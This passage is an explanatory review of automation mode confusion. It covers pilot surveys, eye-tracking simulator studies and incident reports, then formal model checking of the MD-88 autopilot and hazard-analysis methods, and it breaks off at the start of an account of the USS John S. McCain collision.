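Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline who flew the Boeing 737-300, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Experience seemed to help. About half of the pilots with fewer than 1,200 hours on the aircraft agreed with the second statement, compared with a quarter of those with more.

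Only 15 per cent of the pilots replied, and those with an incident to report were probably more likely to, so their accounts are more useful than the percentages. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Most often, the pilot had set a rate of climb or descent that the aircraft could not maintain at a suitable airspeed, and the automation switched from vertical speed mode to one that protects airspeed. In another case, a controller had stopped a climb 2,000 feet early and the crew had not corrected the cruising altitude in the flight computer. When it was time to descend, the aircraft stayed level, and it had slowed from 280 to 190 knots by the time the pilots worked out why. The computer then put the aircraft into a dive at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path.

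Sarter and Woods recruited 20 pilots. Fourteen had flown automated airliners, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300. Each flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator, with an instructor in the other seat. Fewer than six had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route.

The pilots did much worse in the unusual situations. Just before take-off, the experimenters asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, this aircraft's autothrottle drives the thrust levers to take-off power, so if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the step of disconnecting the autothrottle, and three of those realised the omission when asked about it directly. The first officer at Amsterdam had the reverse problem, when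 the autothrottle pulled back the levers he had pushed forward.

Later the experimenters asked the pilots how to leave the approach mode after it had locked on to the runway's radio beams. Three pilots knew all three ways, and seven knew none. Six thought that pressing the approach button again would work, but it would not, much as pressing the LAND button did nothing at Nagoya.

These answers measure what pilots could describe, and a pilot who felt the levers move might still hold them back, as two said they would. Sarter and Woods doubted it, arguing that someone who does not expect the levers to move has no reason to keep a hand on them. That seems right for at least the first second or two. The pilots were also poor judges of their own knowledge, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

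A survey of 168 pilots, apparently Sarter and Woods's later study of Airbus A320 crews, had similar results. *Cockpit Automation and Mode Confusion* (Spencer, 2000) reports that more than 80 per cent had experienced automation surprises. Of these, 39 per cent never found out the reason and another 43 per cent needed somebody to explain it.

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, tested understanding more directly. They described five events in which the automation had worked as designed and asked airline pilots to explain them. All 178 pilots whose questionnaires were usable explained the take-off event, and half of them explained each of the other four.

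| Event | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|
| After a sharp turn towards the runway's radio beam, the aircraft flew through the beam and came back from the other side. | 83% |
| The aircraft was about to level off when the pilot selected an altitude below it. It kept climbing. | 49% |
| The pilot selected a turn immediately after take-off. The aircraft flew straight on. | 48% |
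| The pilot entered a new runway in the flight computer. The aircraft kept its old heading. | 29% |
| The pilot programmed a descent correctly. The aircraft missed an altitude limit on the way down. | 21% |

The first event is easy to explain because a pilot flying by hand would overshoot in the same way. The last two depend on calculations inside the flight computer that the crew cannot see. The second resembles what happened at Bangalore, where the pilot also selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off. Only half the pilots could explain this event, even though they had time to think and were not flying.

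Years of flying, flight hours and rank made no difference to the scores, although experienced pilots in the 737 survey reported less confusion. Sarter and Woods noticed that pilots settle on a few familiar modes and avoid the rest, which may explain the difference. A pilot can learn to avoid confusion without learning what causes it, and will then be no better than a beginner at explaining it.

### Where pilots look

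Knowledge of the modes is of little use to a pilot who doesn't notice that the mode has changed. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes a study of this problem by NASA, Boeing and the University of Illinois, which used an eye tracker to record where pilots were looking. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, each made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles with an experimenter as the other pilot.

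Three times during the flight, the experimenters replaced the displayed mode with one that did not belong in that phase of flight. The aircraft flew as before, so the display was the only clue. Sarter, Mumaw and Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who studies attention, published the results in 2007. Sarter (2024) summarises them in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a review for the FAA.

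The display showed each of the 20 pilots a false mode three times. Each time, between 10 and 12 of them looked at it. One pilot noticed once that the mode was wrong, which is one detection in 60 chances.

The test was hard because the speed and altitude were correct, which gave a pilot who checked them some reason to think all was well. But the same was true at Amsterdam for the first minute, when idle thrust looked normal.

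In a fourth event, the experimenters had each pilot change the cruising altitude. Entering the new figure put the autopilot into a mode called VNAV ALT, in which the aircraft does not begin its descent at the planned point unless the pilot takes an extra step. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four of the 20 pilots made sure the right mode was active in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the VNAV ALT indication but did nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not say why it had not.

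In the most common failure, nine pilots saw the correct mode name but apparently could not tell from it what the aircraft would do. The captain at Nagoya may have had the same problem when he named go-around mode aloud.

On average, the 747-400 pilots spent 2.5 per cent of their time looking at the mode display, in glances of about 0.4 seconds. In an earlier experiment with Airbus A340 pilots, the figure was 4.7 per cent. In a NASA study of ten crews, at least one of the two pilots was looking at it for about 12 per cent of the flight. A low figure is not necessarily a problem, because the display shows a few short labels that may not change for many minutes. Whether pilots look when a label changes matters more.

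One of the experiments in Sarter's review recorded 418 mode changes. Pilots looked at the display within 10 seconds after 47 per cent of the changes, took between 10 and 20 seconds after another 13 per cent, and never looked after the remaining 40 per cent. It made no significant difference whether a pilot or the automation had caused the change. This is surprising, because a pilot who has just pressed a button knows there is something to check. The monitoring pilot checked the display slightly more often than the flying pilot, after 65 per cent of changes compared with 56 per cent.

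*Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) quotes a similar figure from Boeing researchers, who said that 30 to 40 per cent of mode changes go undetected, although a green box appears around each new label.

Pilots' own accounts of how well they monitor modes are more favourable than the simulator results. In a survey reported by AeroSafety World (2010), 276 pilots at a US airline estimated how often they check that a mode is engaged. Sixty-two per cent said they check at least 86 per cent of the time, and only about one in eight said 60 per cent or less. These were different pilots from those in the simulators, and checking one's own selection is easier than catching every change, but the gap is still wide enough to suggest that pilots look less often than they think.

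Eye trackers do not reliably show what a pilot has noticed. Mumaw and Billman point out that a pilot can look at a display while thinking about a holiday or listening to the radio, and can notice movement in peripheral vision without looking directly at it. Memory tests avoid this problem. In one small study, researchers interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots six times during each of two simulated flights and asked what the instruments had shown. The pilots remembered altitude, speed and engine power well. They could say that some mode had been engaged, but usually could not say which one.

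Pilots prefer to watch the aircraft rather than the automation, which is sensible as long as the aircraft's behaviour reveals a problem quickly. Johnson and Pritchett tested this in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, using the same pair of modes as in the Strasbourg crash. Twelve airline pilots flew approaches in flight path angle mode. On one approach, an experimenter secretly triggered vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft descended much too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not notice the high descent rate before the aircraft was well off its path.

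That result makes the Strasbourg crew's 58 seconds of inattention look less remarkable. It is not evidence of what the captain believed, because in this study an experimenter made the error for the pilots.

### Boxes, sounds and simpler displays

Highlighting a mode change does not ensure that pilots notice it. In 2006 the FAA recommended that a mode label be boxed or flashed for about ten seconds when an armed mode becomes active. Boeing's green box already did roughly this, so its researchers' figure of 30 to 40 per cent measures the problem that remains even with a box. None of the three pilots on Asiana 214 remembered seeing the box around HOLD.

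A pilot can notice a sound without looking in the right place. Spencer, an Air Force pilot who had flown the automated Boeing 757, used research into hearing and attention to argue for spoken or other audible alerts that would tell the crew what had changed. Pilots already had an altitude alerter, which sounds when the aircraft strays from its selected altitude. But in a NASA study of 500 incident reports that he cites, air traffic controllers detected half of the altitude errors on highly automated aircraft, and the alerter prompted only 10 per cent of the recoveries. These figures understate the alerter's effect, because a crew that hears it and corrects the altitude at once has little to report.

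The 747-400 experiment allows a rough estimate of how much an alert alone could help. In the VNAV ALT event, four of the 20 pilots acted correctly, nine looked at the label without acting, and seven apparently never looked. Assuming the four successful pilots all looked, four of the 13 who looked acted on what they saw. If a sound had made the other seven look, and they had understood the label at the same rate, about two of them would have acted, and about 14 of the 20 pilots would still have missed their descent. The sample is small, and a sound might also make people think harder, but an alert that only announces "VNAV ALT" seems unlikely to help the nine who had already read it.

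Other designs are meant to make the display easier to understand. A typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes. According to Rosenkrans, Boeing researchers designed a replacement with seven, whose labels describe what the aircraft will do, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN". A preview line would show the effect of a new target. If the captain at San Francisco had seen a preview of the climb to 3,000 feet, he could have reconsidered before it began.

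Another approach puts the information where pilots already look. *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019) argues for simpler and more intuitive ways of indicating modes on the main display. One such design, implemented on a Boeing 777 display, draws a green border around each reading that the autopilot is controlling, so a pilot checking the speed would see in the same glance whether the autopilot was controlling it. This design fits the eye-tracking evidence better than a larger label does. A fair trial would need to record what pilots did after looking, because on the 747-400 counting glances would have scored nine failures as successes.

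Training is the remaining option, and the cheapest for aircraft already in service. Mumaw reported that courses mostly taught pilots how to operate the automation, with little on why a mode existed or when to use it. Boeing was preparing material to fill that gap. Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching four things about every mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it does when it reaches the target or fails to. Nobody had taught the Amsterdam crew which altimeter supplied the autothrottle's data.

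### Surprises on ordinary flights

The simulator studies show how pilots respond once something has gone wrong, but not how often it does. To find out how often, de Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise*, asking each about the last time they had said something like "What is it doing now?" The pilots were experienced, with a median of 7,500 flight hours.

De Boer and Hurts estimated that a pilot has about three automation surprises a year. The median pilot in the sample made 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise every 110 flights. About 90 per cent of the surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong altitude or speed. One pilot reported damage to the aircraft. The researchers expected each pilot to have a reportable event about once every three years.

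Some of these surprises probably came from real faults rather than mode confusion. Pilots gave a system malfunction as a cause of 63 per cent of the events. In *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), a further analysis of the same survey, de Boer and Dekker interpreted this as a sign that the pilots had not understood the system, since aircraft systems seldom fail. They may well be right about many of the events, but they rejected what most of the pilots had told them without checking any individual case.

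The survey also leaves out every confusion that nobody noticed. A pilot who flies in the wrong mode for ten minutes without noticing and lands safely has no surprise to report. In the 747-400 experiment, nearly all of the false mode displays would have gone unreported for this reason.

### Whether "loss of mode awareness" explains anything

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who research safety and human error, object to much of the vocabulary in this field. They argue that attributing a crash to a crew's "loss of mode awareness" only renames the outcome, since the evidence for the loss is that the crew acted as if they did not know the mode. The same goes for "complacency", which investigators tend to identify only after an accident.

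The objection is a good one against an accident report that stops at the label "loss of mode awareness". Saying that the Turkish Airlines crew lost mode awareness adds nothing to the fact that they left the thrust levers alone. It also suggests that pilots should pay more attention, which would have done little for a pilot who read the mode label but did not know what it implied.

This criticism applies less to the experiments. In the 747-400 study, the researchers knew which mode was active, recorded where the pilots looked and what they did, and then tested their knowledge of the modes. They could therefore distinguish pilots who had not looked from pilots who had looked but not understood, even on flights where nothing bad happened. "Mode awareness" then covers several things that researchers can measure separately.

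Defenders of "complacency" have a similar answer. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who proposed an influential model of overreliance on automation, would judge an operator's attention against a standard for how it should be distributed, which an operator can fail to meet whether or not an accident follows. The weakness in this answer is the standard. Three decades after the first 737 studies, Sarter's review still found significant gaps in knowledge of effective scanning, and most of the 20 eye-tracking studies she examined had recorded only one of the two pilots. Without an agreed figure for how often a pilot should look at the mode display, an investigator can always say that a pilot looked too rarely and call it complacency.

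De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to test Parasuraman and Manzey's complacency model against one in which people fit what they see into their existing picture of the situation until the mismatch becomes too obvious to ignore. They took the complacency model to predict that a surprise will sharply reduce trust in the automation, that an alarm or a colleague will usually have to point out the problem, and that overtrust will be the main cause. The survey results seemed to contradict all three predictions. Fifty-nine per cent of the pilots who reported a surprise trusted the automation as much as before, 89 per cent had noticed the problem themselves, and few blamed overtrust.

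This support is weaker than it looks. The researchers asked pilots to recall their own moment of surprise, so most were bound to say that they had noticed it themselves. Few people describe themselves as complacent. The figures for causes also need care. De Boer and Dekker give overtrust as 12 per cent, but that is its share of all 315 reasons the pilots ticked. Pilots cited it in 38 of 180 events, or 21 per cent. That is apparently about as often as they cited lack of knowledge of the aircraft's systems, which de Boer and Dekker put at 19 per cent and which their preferred model treats as the main cause.

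The finding on trust is better supported, and it is evidence against the claim that one bad experience makes people wary. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) still presents the two approaches as fundamentally different. For cockpit design they may be closer than that, since both predict that a pilot who is wrong about the mode will look in the wrong place.

### Incident reports and the missing accident rate

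Airlines and regulators also collect pilots' reports of things that went wrong, which are good for finding causes that experimenters are unlikely to think of. In a 2007 report that Rosenkrans quotes, the first officer of a DC-9 was cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe and accidentally switched the aircraft from altitude hold into a climb. Turbulence hid the change until the altitude alerter sounded. In another, the wake of a preceding aircraft pushed a Boeing 737's autoflight system out of the mode that was following the assigned heading. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft was about 70 degrees off course by the time a controller intervened.

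The largest official review of such reports is *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation* (2008), by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of the US government and the aviation industry. The team collected 480 incident and accident reports from US airlines and studied 50 recent ones in detail. In nearly all of the 50, the crew either did not understand what the automation was doing or did not know how to make it stop. In all 50, the crew failed to return the aircraft promptly to its intended path.

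Crews may recover more often than these 50 cases suggest, because the team picked cases that involved trouble with modes or with the aircraft's speed and height, and a crew that recovers promptly may never file a report. The cases are better evidence of what goes wrong after the first error. Crews who switched to a different level of automation often made matters worse, because they still did not know what the first level had been doing. The team nevertheless advised pilots to move to a simpler level whenever the aircraft departs from its path, and if necessary to switch off all the automation and fly by hand. The advice is sound if pilots switch off enough of the automation. At San Francisco, the trainee disconnected the autopilot but left the autothrottle on, in a mode he had misunderstood.

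To calculate an accident rate for mode confusion, we would need to count the accidents it caused and the flights on which it could have caused one. None of these methods provides both counts. In a simulator, the experimenters decide how often the mode goes wrong, so we can't infer from one detection in 60 how often a real display misleads pilots. Incident reports omit an unknown number of events, including most of the false altimeter readings before the Amsterdam crash.

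The Dutch survey comes closest, because it has a known number of pilots and an estimate of how much they fly. But it recorded one case of damage among 180 surprises, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 7,000 to one in 33. It also excludes pilots who died in accidents.

Observers in the cockpit can avoid some of these problems because they see errors that pilots would forget or not report. Spencer describes a University of Texas project that audited 184 crews at three airlines in 1997 and 1998. Sixty-eight per cent of the crews made at least one error. The largest group of errors involved the automation (31 per cent), and most of these were failures to verify a setting. About 12 per cent of all errors led to an undesired aircraft state. This is close to the Dutch figure for surprises, although errors and surprises are different events. The project could not estimate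 an accident rate, because accidents are so rare that it would have needed observers on millions of flights.

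## Finding mode confusion with a formal model of the MD-88 autopilot

Simulator studies and surveys can record a confusion only after a pilot has experienced it. Some computer scientists try to find confusions earlier by describing the automation and the pilot's mental model as two simple state machines, then using a program to search for inputs after which the two no longer match. Several groups have tried this on the same event, an altitude overshoot that Everett Palmer of NASA's Ames Research Center observed in a flight simulator.

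### The overshoot

In Palmer's study, 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators, and he described five cases in which a crew strayed from its altitude. Rushby (2002) retells this one in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

The crew had abandoned a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet when a controller cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet in the altitude window, which armed the autopilot to capture that altitude, and selected vertical speed mode at about 2,000 feet a minute. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, he switched to a mode that climbs at a chosen airspeed, and the capture stayed armed.

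Three seconds later the autopilot changed by itself to its capture mode, which levels the aircraft off smoothly. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. This put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode with nothing armed, because the autopilot had cleared the armed setting when the capture began. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet still climbing at that rate. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

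The captain was wrong about the cause. The capture had armed and had started on time, and he had cancelled it himself.

*Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, a slide about the incident, puts the mode change between the moment the pilot reached for the wheel and the moment he touched it. He had just looked at the altimeter and the mode display, so his information was correct when he got it, and nobody could have read the display again and stopped a moving hand in that tenth of a second. He had a later chance to catch the problem, since the aircraft needed roughly another 15 seconds to reach 5,000 feet. But the only sign on the mode display that the capture was gone was a blank space where "ALT" had been.

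### Two machines, one set of inputs

A state machine consists of a set of states and a rule for what each input does in each state. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) models the autopilot as one state machine and a plausible mental model of it as another. In the mental model, the climb mode determines how the aircraft climbs, and the capture determines where it stops. Once on, the capture stays on until the pilot cancels it or the aircraft reaches the target altitude.

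The table gives the next state after each input. "Climb mode" covers selecting vertical speed or airspeed mode and turning either mode's dial. A dash means the input changes nothing or is left out of the simplified machine.

| State | Climb mode | ALT button | Aircraft nears target | Aircraft reaches target | Altitude hold button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot: holding | Not armed | – | – | – | – |
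| Autopilot: not armed | – | Armed | – | – | Holding |
| Autopilot: armed | – | Not armed | Capturing | Holding | Holding |
| Autopilot: capturing | Not armed | – | – | Holding | Holding |
| Mental model: holding | Capture off | – | – | – | – |
| Mental model: capture off | – | Capture on | – | – | Holding |
| Mental model: capture on | – | Capture off | – | Holding | Holding |

The autopilot has one more state than the mental model, but that alone is harmless. A pilot can ignore the difference between "armed" and "capturing" as long as the aircraft levels off from both. The two machines are therefore consistent if the autopilot is always in either "armed" or "capturing" when the mental model is in "capture on".

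| Input | Autopilot | Mental model | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, level at 2,100 feet | Holding | Holding | Yes |
| The captain selects vertical speed | Not armed | Capture off | Yes |
| The captain arms the capture | Armed | Capture on | Yes |
| The aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Capturing | Capture on | Yes |
| The captain turns the vertical speed wheel | Not armed | Capture on | No |

In the simulator, the captain armed the capture before selecting vertical speed, but this order does not affect the result. He also changed to airspeed mode during the climb, and both machines correctly predict that the capture stayed armed. His most recent experience therefore supported his mental model shortly before it failed.

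### Searching every reachable state

A person can follow five steps by hand, but Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, used Murphi, a model checker from Stanford University. A model checker tries every sequence of inputs that a finite machine allows.

His version tracks the autopilot's vertical mode (vertical speed, airspeed, capture or hold), whether a capture is armed, and whether the mental model has a capture on. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 conceivable combinations. Six events can change them: the pilot selects vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold, or presses the ALT button, or the aircraft nears or reaches the target. Rushby also wrote down the condition that must always hold:

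capture on in the mental model ⇔ (capture armed or capture mode active)

Murphi starts from the initial combination, applies each event to it and keeps any combination it has not already found. It repeats this with each new combination until it finds no more. If the condition fails, it stops and prints the events that led to the failure. On a desktop computer of the period, it took 0.24 seconds to print the sequence for Palmer's overshoot, in which the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears the target and the pilot then selects vertical speed.

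The model contains almost no physics, so the aircraft can "reach" the target without first coming near it. Rushby made the model this permissive on purpose. The extra sequences of events it allows can cause false alarms, but they cannot hide a disagreement of this kind that would appear in a stricter model.

Palmer and Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer now at MIT, had already examined a specification of the autopilot by hand and proposed a repair in 1997. Under their repair, the capture would stay armed until the autopilot went into altitude hold, so turning the wheel before then would no longer cancel it. Rushby put the repair into his model, and Murphi found a new mismatch. If the pilot armed a capture and then pressed altitude hold, the autopilot cancelled the capture, but it stayed armed in the mental model. A pilot who paused the climb at 3,000 feet and then resumed it could again go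 through 5,000 feet. Leveson and Palmer had not reported this problem, although they had warned that their repair might disturb other behaviour and make the autopilot switch back and forth between modes.

Rushby then let the capture stay armed during altitude hold. The next run produced a scenario in which the pilot arms the capture, gets near the target and presses ALT again to cancel. The capture is no longer armed, but the autopilot is still in capture mode and still levelling off. Rushby wrote that the best remedy was not obvious and, for simplicity, made the autopilot ignore the ALT button during a capture.

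That version passed. Murphi reached seven combinations and applied 41 events, which is six events in each combination minus the one blocked button press.

Passing the check means less than it seems to, because blocking the button also changed the mental model. The pilot in Rushby's model knows that the ALT button does nothing during a capture, whereas the Nagoya crew probably did not know that their LAND button did nothing in go-around mode. The final model also lets a pilot press altitude hold with a capture armed, and then lets the autopilot leave altitude hold by itself if the aircraft counts as near the target. Rushby had meant altitude hold to suspend the capture until the pilot chose a climb mode again. Murphi accepted the sequence because Rushby had set it to compare only whether a capture was on, and one was on in both state machines.

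Rushby wrote that he was only explaining the method and had no idea whether his specification was accurate, so the results may not apply to a real MD-88.

### Forgetful pilots and a forgetful driver

Rushby also modeled a pilot with a bad memory by adding an event called "whoops", which could flip the pilot's belief about the capture to the wrong value at any moment. As expected, Murphi found many errors. Rushby then gave the autopilot a light that was on exactly when a capture was armed, and had the pilot read it before each action. With this change the errors disappeared, at least after every pilot action.

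This is a generous assumption, since pilots in eye-tracking studies often missed mode changes. The model also treats reading the light and acting as a single step, so the mode cannot change between them, although it did in Palmer's simulator. The repaired autopilot would tolerate such a change because turning the wheel no longer cancels the capture, but a light on the original autopilot would not have prevented the captain's error.

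*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes how Asaf Degani, then at San Jose State University, forgot that his car's cruise control was engaged. He had set it to 40 miles an hour on a rainy night. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 for some ten miles. At his exit he lifted his foot, expecting the car to slow down for a bend into a busy intersection. Just below 40 the cruise control took over, and he lost control of the car as it sped into the intersection, which was empty at the time.

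While the driver pressed the accelerator, this car's cruise control could be in either of two states. It could be switched on with no speed set, in which case the car would keep slowing after the driver released the pedal, or it could be engaged but temporarily overridden, in which case it would resume at 40. The switches were in the same position in both states, and no light showed which one the car was in. Andre and Degani concluded that even a driver with a complete and accurate mental model could not predict what the car would do without remembering what he had pressed.

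The MD-88 captain needed a better mental model or a different autopilot, but Degani's problem was forgetting, so he needed an indicator light. Comparing two state machines would have missed his problem unless someone had included forgetting in the comparison.

### A definition in symbols

The operator's senses can be as unreliable as the operator's memory. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, built them into a formal definition. They call the machine's required behaviour REQ and the operator's mental model of it REQᴹ. SENSE turns events in the world into what the operator perceives, and SENSEᴹ is the operator's own idea of what he or she can perceive. With all four cut down to what matters for safety, a mode confusion occurs if and only if

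SENSEᴹ(REQᴹ) ⋢ SENSE(REQ)

In words, the machine's behaviour, as the operator senses it, fails to refine the mental model. A machine refines a mental model if it does only what the model allows and refuses only what the model allows it to refuse. Bredereke and Lankenau express this with traces, which are sequences of events, and failures. A failure is a pair (s, X), where s is a trace and X is a set of events that the system may refuse after it. P refines S if

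traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S)

For the overshoot, let s be the inputs up to the turn of the wheel and let X contain "level off at 5,000 feet". The MD-88 autopilot can refuse to level off after s, so (s, X) is one of its failures. The captain's mental model does not have this failure, so the autopilot is not a refinement of the mental model.

The relation runs in only one direction. A pilot who knows she can't predict which of two things the autopilot will do is not confused under this definition, because either outcome fits her model. Others who used model checkers had required the two machines to match exactly, and Bredereke and Lankenau suspected that they had picked up this habit from their tools. Bredereke and Lankenau's definition is closer to the ordinary idea of a false belief, since knowing that you don't know something is not a false belief. They add that a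 mental model with too many open possibilities soon becomes too much to keep track of.

The definition is also broader than a false belief because it compares everything the machine could do with everything the operator would expect. It therefore identifies potential confusion, and a pilot counts as confused even about a mode that never comes up.

Bredereke and Lankenau tried this approach on Rolland, a motorised wheelchair that steers around obstacles for its user. Writing down what the user can see exposed one problem before they ran any check. The back of the chair swings outwards in a tight turn, so the chair may brake for an obstacle behind the user, where he can't see it. The checker then found that the user wrongly believed the wheels straightened whenever the chair stood still. A user who doesn't know that he can turn the wheels before setting off may fail to get around a nearby object.

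The user was Lankenau himself, who knew the chair well and had seen its source code. The researchers corrected the mistaken belief about the wheels in his mental model and did not change the chair. The checker then found no further confusions among roughly 100,000 states, but this proof applies to only one expert, and only while he remembers everything he knows about the chair.

### Leveson's list of design features

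Leveson's group started from the design instead of the operator. They listed six design features that make mode confusion more likely and that an analyst can look for in a specification. The cases already described include an example of each.

| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | At Strasbourg one window showed both an angle and a descent rate. |
| Inconsistent behaviour | The Boeing 777's autothrottle woke up at low speed in most modes but not in HOLD. |
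| Indirect mode change | The MD-88 autopilot started its capture by itself. |
| Limit on the operator's authority | At Nagoya no amount of force on the column would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode. |
| Unintended side effect | Near Amsterdam, selecting vertical speed allowed the landing mode to start. |
| Lack of feedback | Degani's car did not show that the cruise control was engaged. |

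In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues applied the list to a flight management system loosely based on the MD-11's, with many invented details. If a descent was too fast, the system would level the aircraft off by itself. It put a message about the speed on the pilot's keypad unit but left the mode display unchanged. They also found that two messages that look like a pair were inconsistent. "ADD DRAG" required the pilot to extend the speed brakes, while "REDUCE DRAG" required nothing, because the system would add thrust if the speed kept falling.

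Leveson's group had concluded from the MD-88 that a specification of the software was not enough to reveal such errors, so Rodriguez and colleagues also modelled what the user expects. Byrnes and Sturton, in *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, went some way without an operator. They turned features from the list into formulas that a program can check. With u for the user's input, m for the present mode and m′ for the next, the absence of indirect mode changes is

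(u = none) → (m′ = m)

They checked four such formulas against the international standard for adaptive cruise control, which holds either a set speed or a distance from the car in front, and found 116 violations. They then modelled eight traffic situations with a driver who acts on the wrong mode and corrects the mistake after a delay. In 62 of the 116 cases, the confusion could cause a crash that a driver who knew the mode would have avoided.

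The figure of 62 is more useful than the 116. Adaptive cruise control is designed to switch between holding a speed and following a slower car without the driver's input, but the formula still counts this as a violation.

### Hazard analysis for mode confusion

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from Leveson's group, can begin before there is any software to check. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram showing who or what controls what, and what feedback each controller receives. They then list the commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances and work out what could lead a controller to give one.

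On the MD-88, an analyst might list "the captain turns the vertical speed wheel during a capture" and ask why a captain would do that. He might think that turning the wheel leaves the capture armed. The analyst could then require that the capture stay armed when the wheel is turned, or add a warning whenever the aircraft climbs towards the selected altitude with nothing armed.

*System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts system theoretic process analysis (STPA) to mode confusion, using the Boeing 777's autopilot as its example. The analysis describes each controller's process model, which represents what that controller controls, and looks for feedback that would leave the model wrong. *The Use of System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on Novel Tiltrotor Aircraft* (Basnight, 2025) applies STPA to aircraft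 that take off like helicopters and cruise like aeroplanes. Most tiltrotor pilots trained on either helicopters or aeroplanes, so two pilots in the same cockpit may have different mental models.

STPA can cover training, procedures and organisations, which are hard to represent in a seven-state machine, but it depends on somebody thinking of the right scenario. Leveson and Palmer knew the MD-88 problem as well as anyone, but in their inspection by hand they did not report the altitude hold problem that Murphi found in under a second. Where a specification exists, exhaustive search is the safer choice for checking the mode logic itself.

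### Where the mental model comes from

A program can compare the autopilot with a mental model only if someone supplies the mental model. Engineers can describe a machine because they are designing it, but Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, found that models of people are seldom available and much harder to build. Researchers have derived such models from training manuals, interviews and observation. Bredereke and Lankenau warn that users keep learning and forgetting, and that what they say may differ from what they act on.

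Rushby answered that nobody needs a particular pilot's mental model. He thought most reported surprises came from automation so badly designed that no plausible model could fit it. This argument is persuasive for the MD-88, where the assumed beliefs are simple and reasonable. It is less helpful for the trainee captain at San Francisco, who expected a protection he knew from the Airbus A320. For such cases, Rushby suggested checking the mental model from one aircraft against the automation of another. Comparing the A320 with the 777 in this way might have shown Asiana's instructors what to teach first.

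He also proposed starting with the model in the training manual and removing the parts people rarely use, because psychologists had found that operators simplify this way. Lankenau's belief about the wheels was one such simplification.

Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, accept that an operator's knowledge of a complex system is always incomplete. They require it to be sound, meaning that whatever the operator knows or infers is true, and adequate, meaning that the operator can always recognise when the system is misbehaving. The MD-88 captain's knowledge was unsound, because he would have wrongly inferred that the aircraft would stop at 5,000 feet. A driver who relied on the display in Degani's car could not have adequate knowledge.

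None of these checks shows how often a problem would occur. Murphi reports a sequence whether pilots would meet it daily or once in a century, which helps find rare faults but makes it harder to decide which to repair. Simulator results and incident reports can't supply a rate either, including Palmer's five deviations in about 44 hours of simulated flying and the ten pilot reports of altitude errors in *Altitude deviations*.

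Simulation can supply some of the timing that Rushby left out. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines it with model checking to look for automation surprises. To estimate how often the MD-88 sequence would occur, an airline would still have to count how often its pilots touch the vertical speed wheel during a capture, which it could do from recorded flights.

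## Control moved between consoles on USS John S. McCain and a Predator drone

The formal models of the MD-88 have one pilot and one autopilot. On a warship or in a drone's ground station, several people may sit at consoles that can all operate the same machinery. The mode then includes which console has control, because turning a ship's wheel has no effect unless its console has control of steering.

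On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. Three minutes earlier, the helmsman had reported that he had lost steering. The steering worked throughout, but control of it had moved to the console beside him, and neither he nor the sailor at that console knew.

The NTSB, which also investigates accidents at sea, published its findings in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019). PassageMaker reprinted all 27 findings. The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* include a timeline, with most times given to the second.

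### How one console could take control from another

In 2016 the Navy replaced the McCain's traditional steering controls with a touch-screen system, the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, which needed fewer sailors on the bridge. The sailor at the helm steered the ship and normally also set its speed, but the captain could give control of the speed to a second sailor at the lee helm, the station next to it. The ship could also be steered from other stations, including after steering, at the back of the ship.

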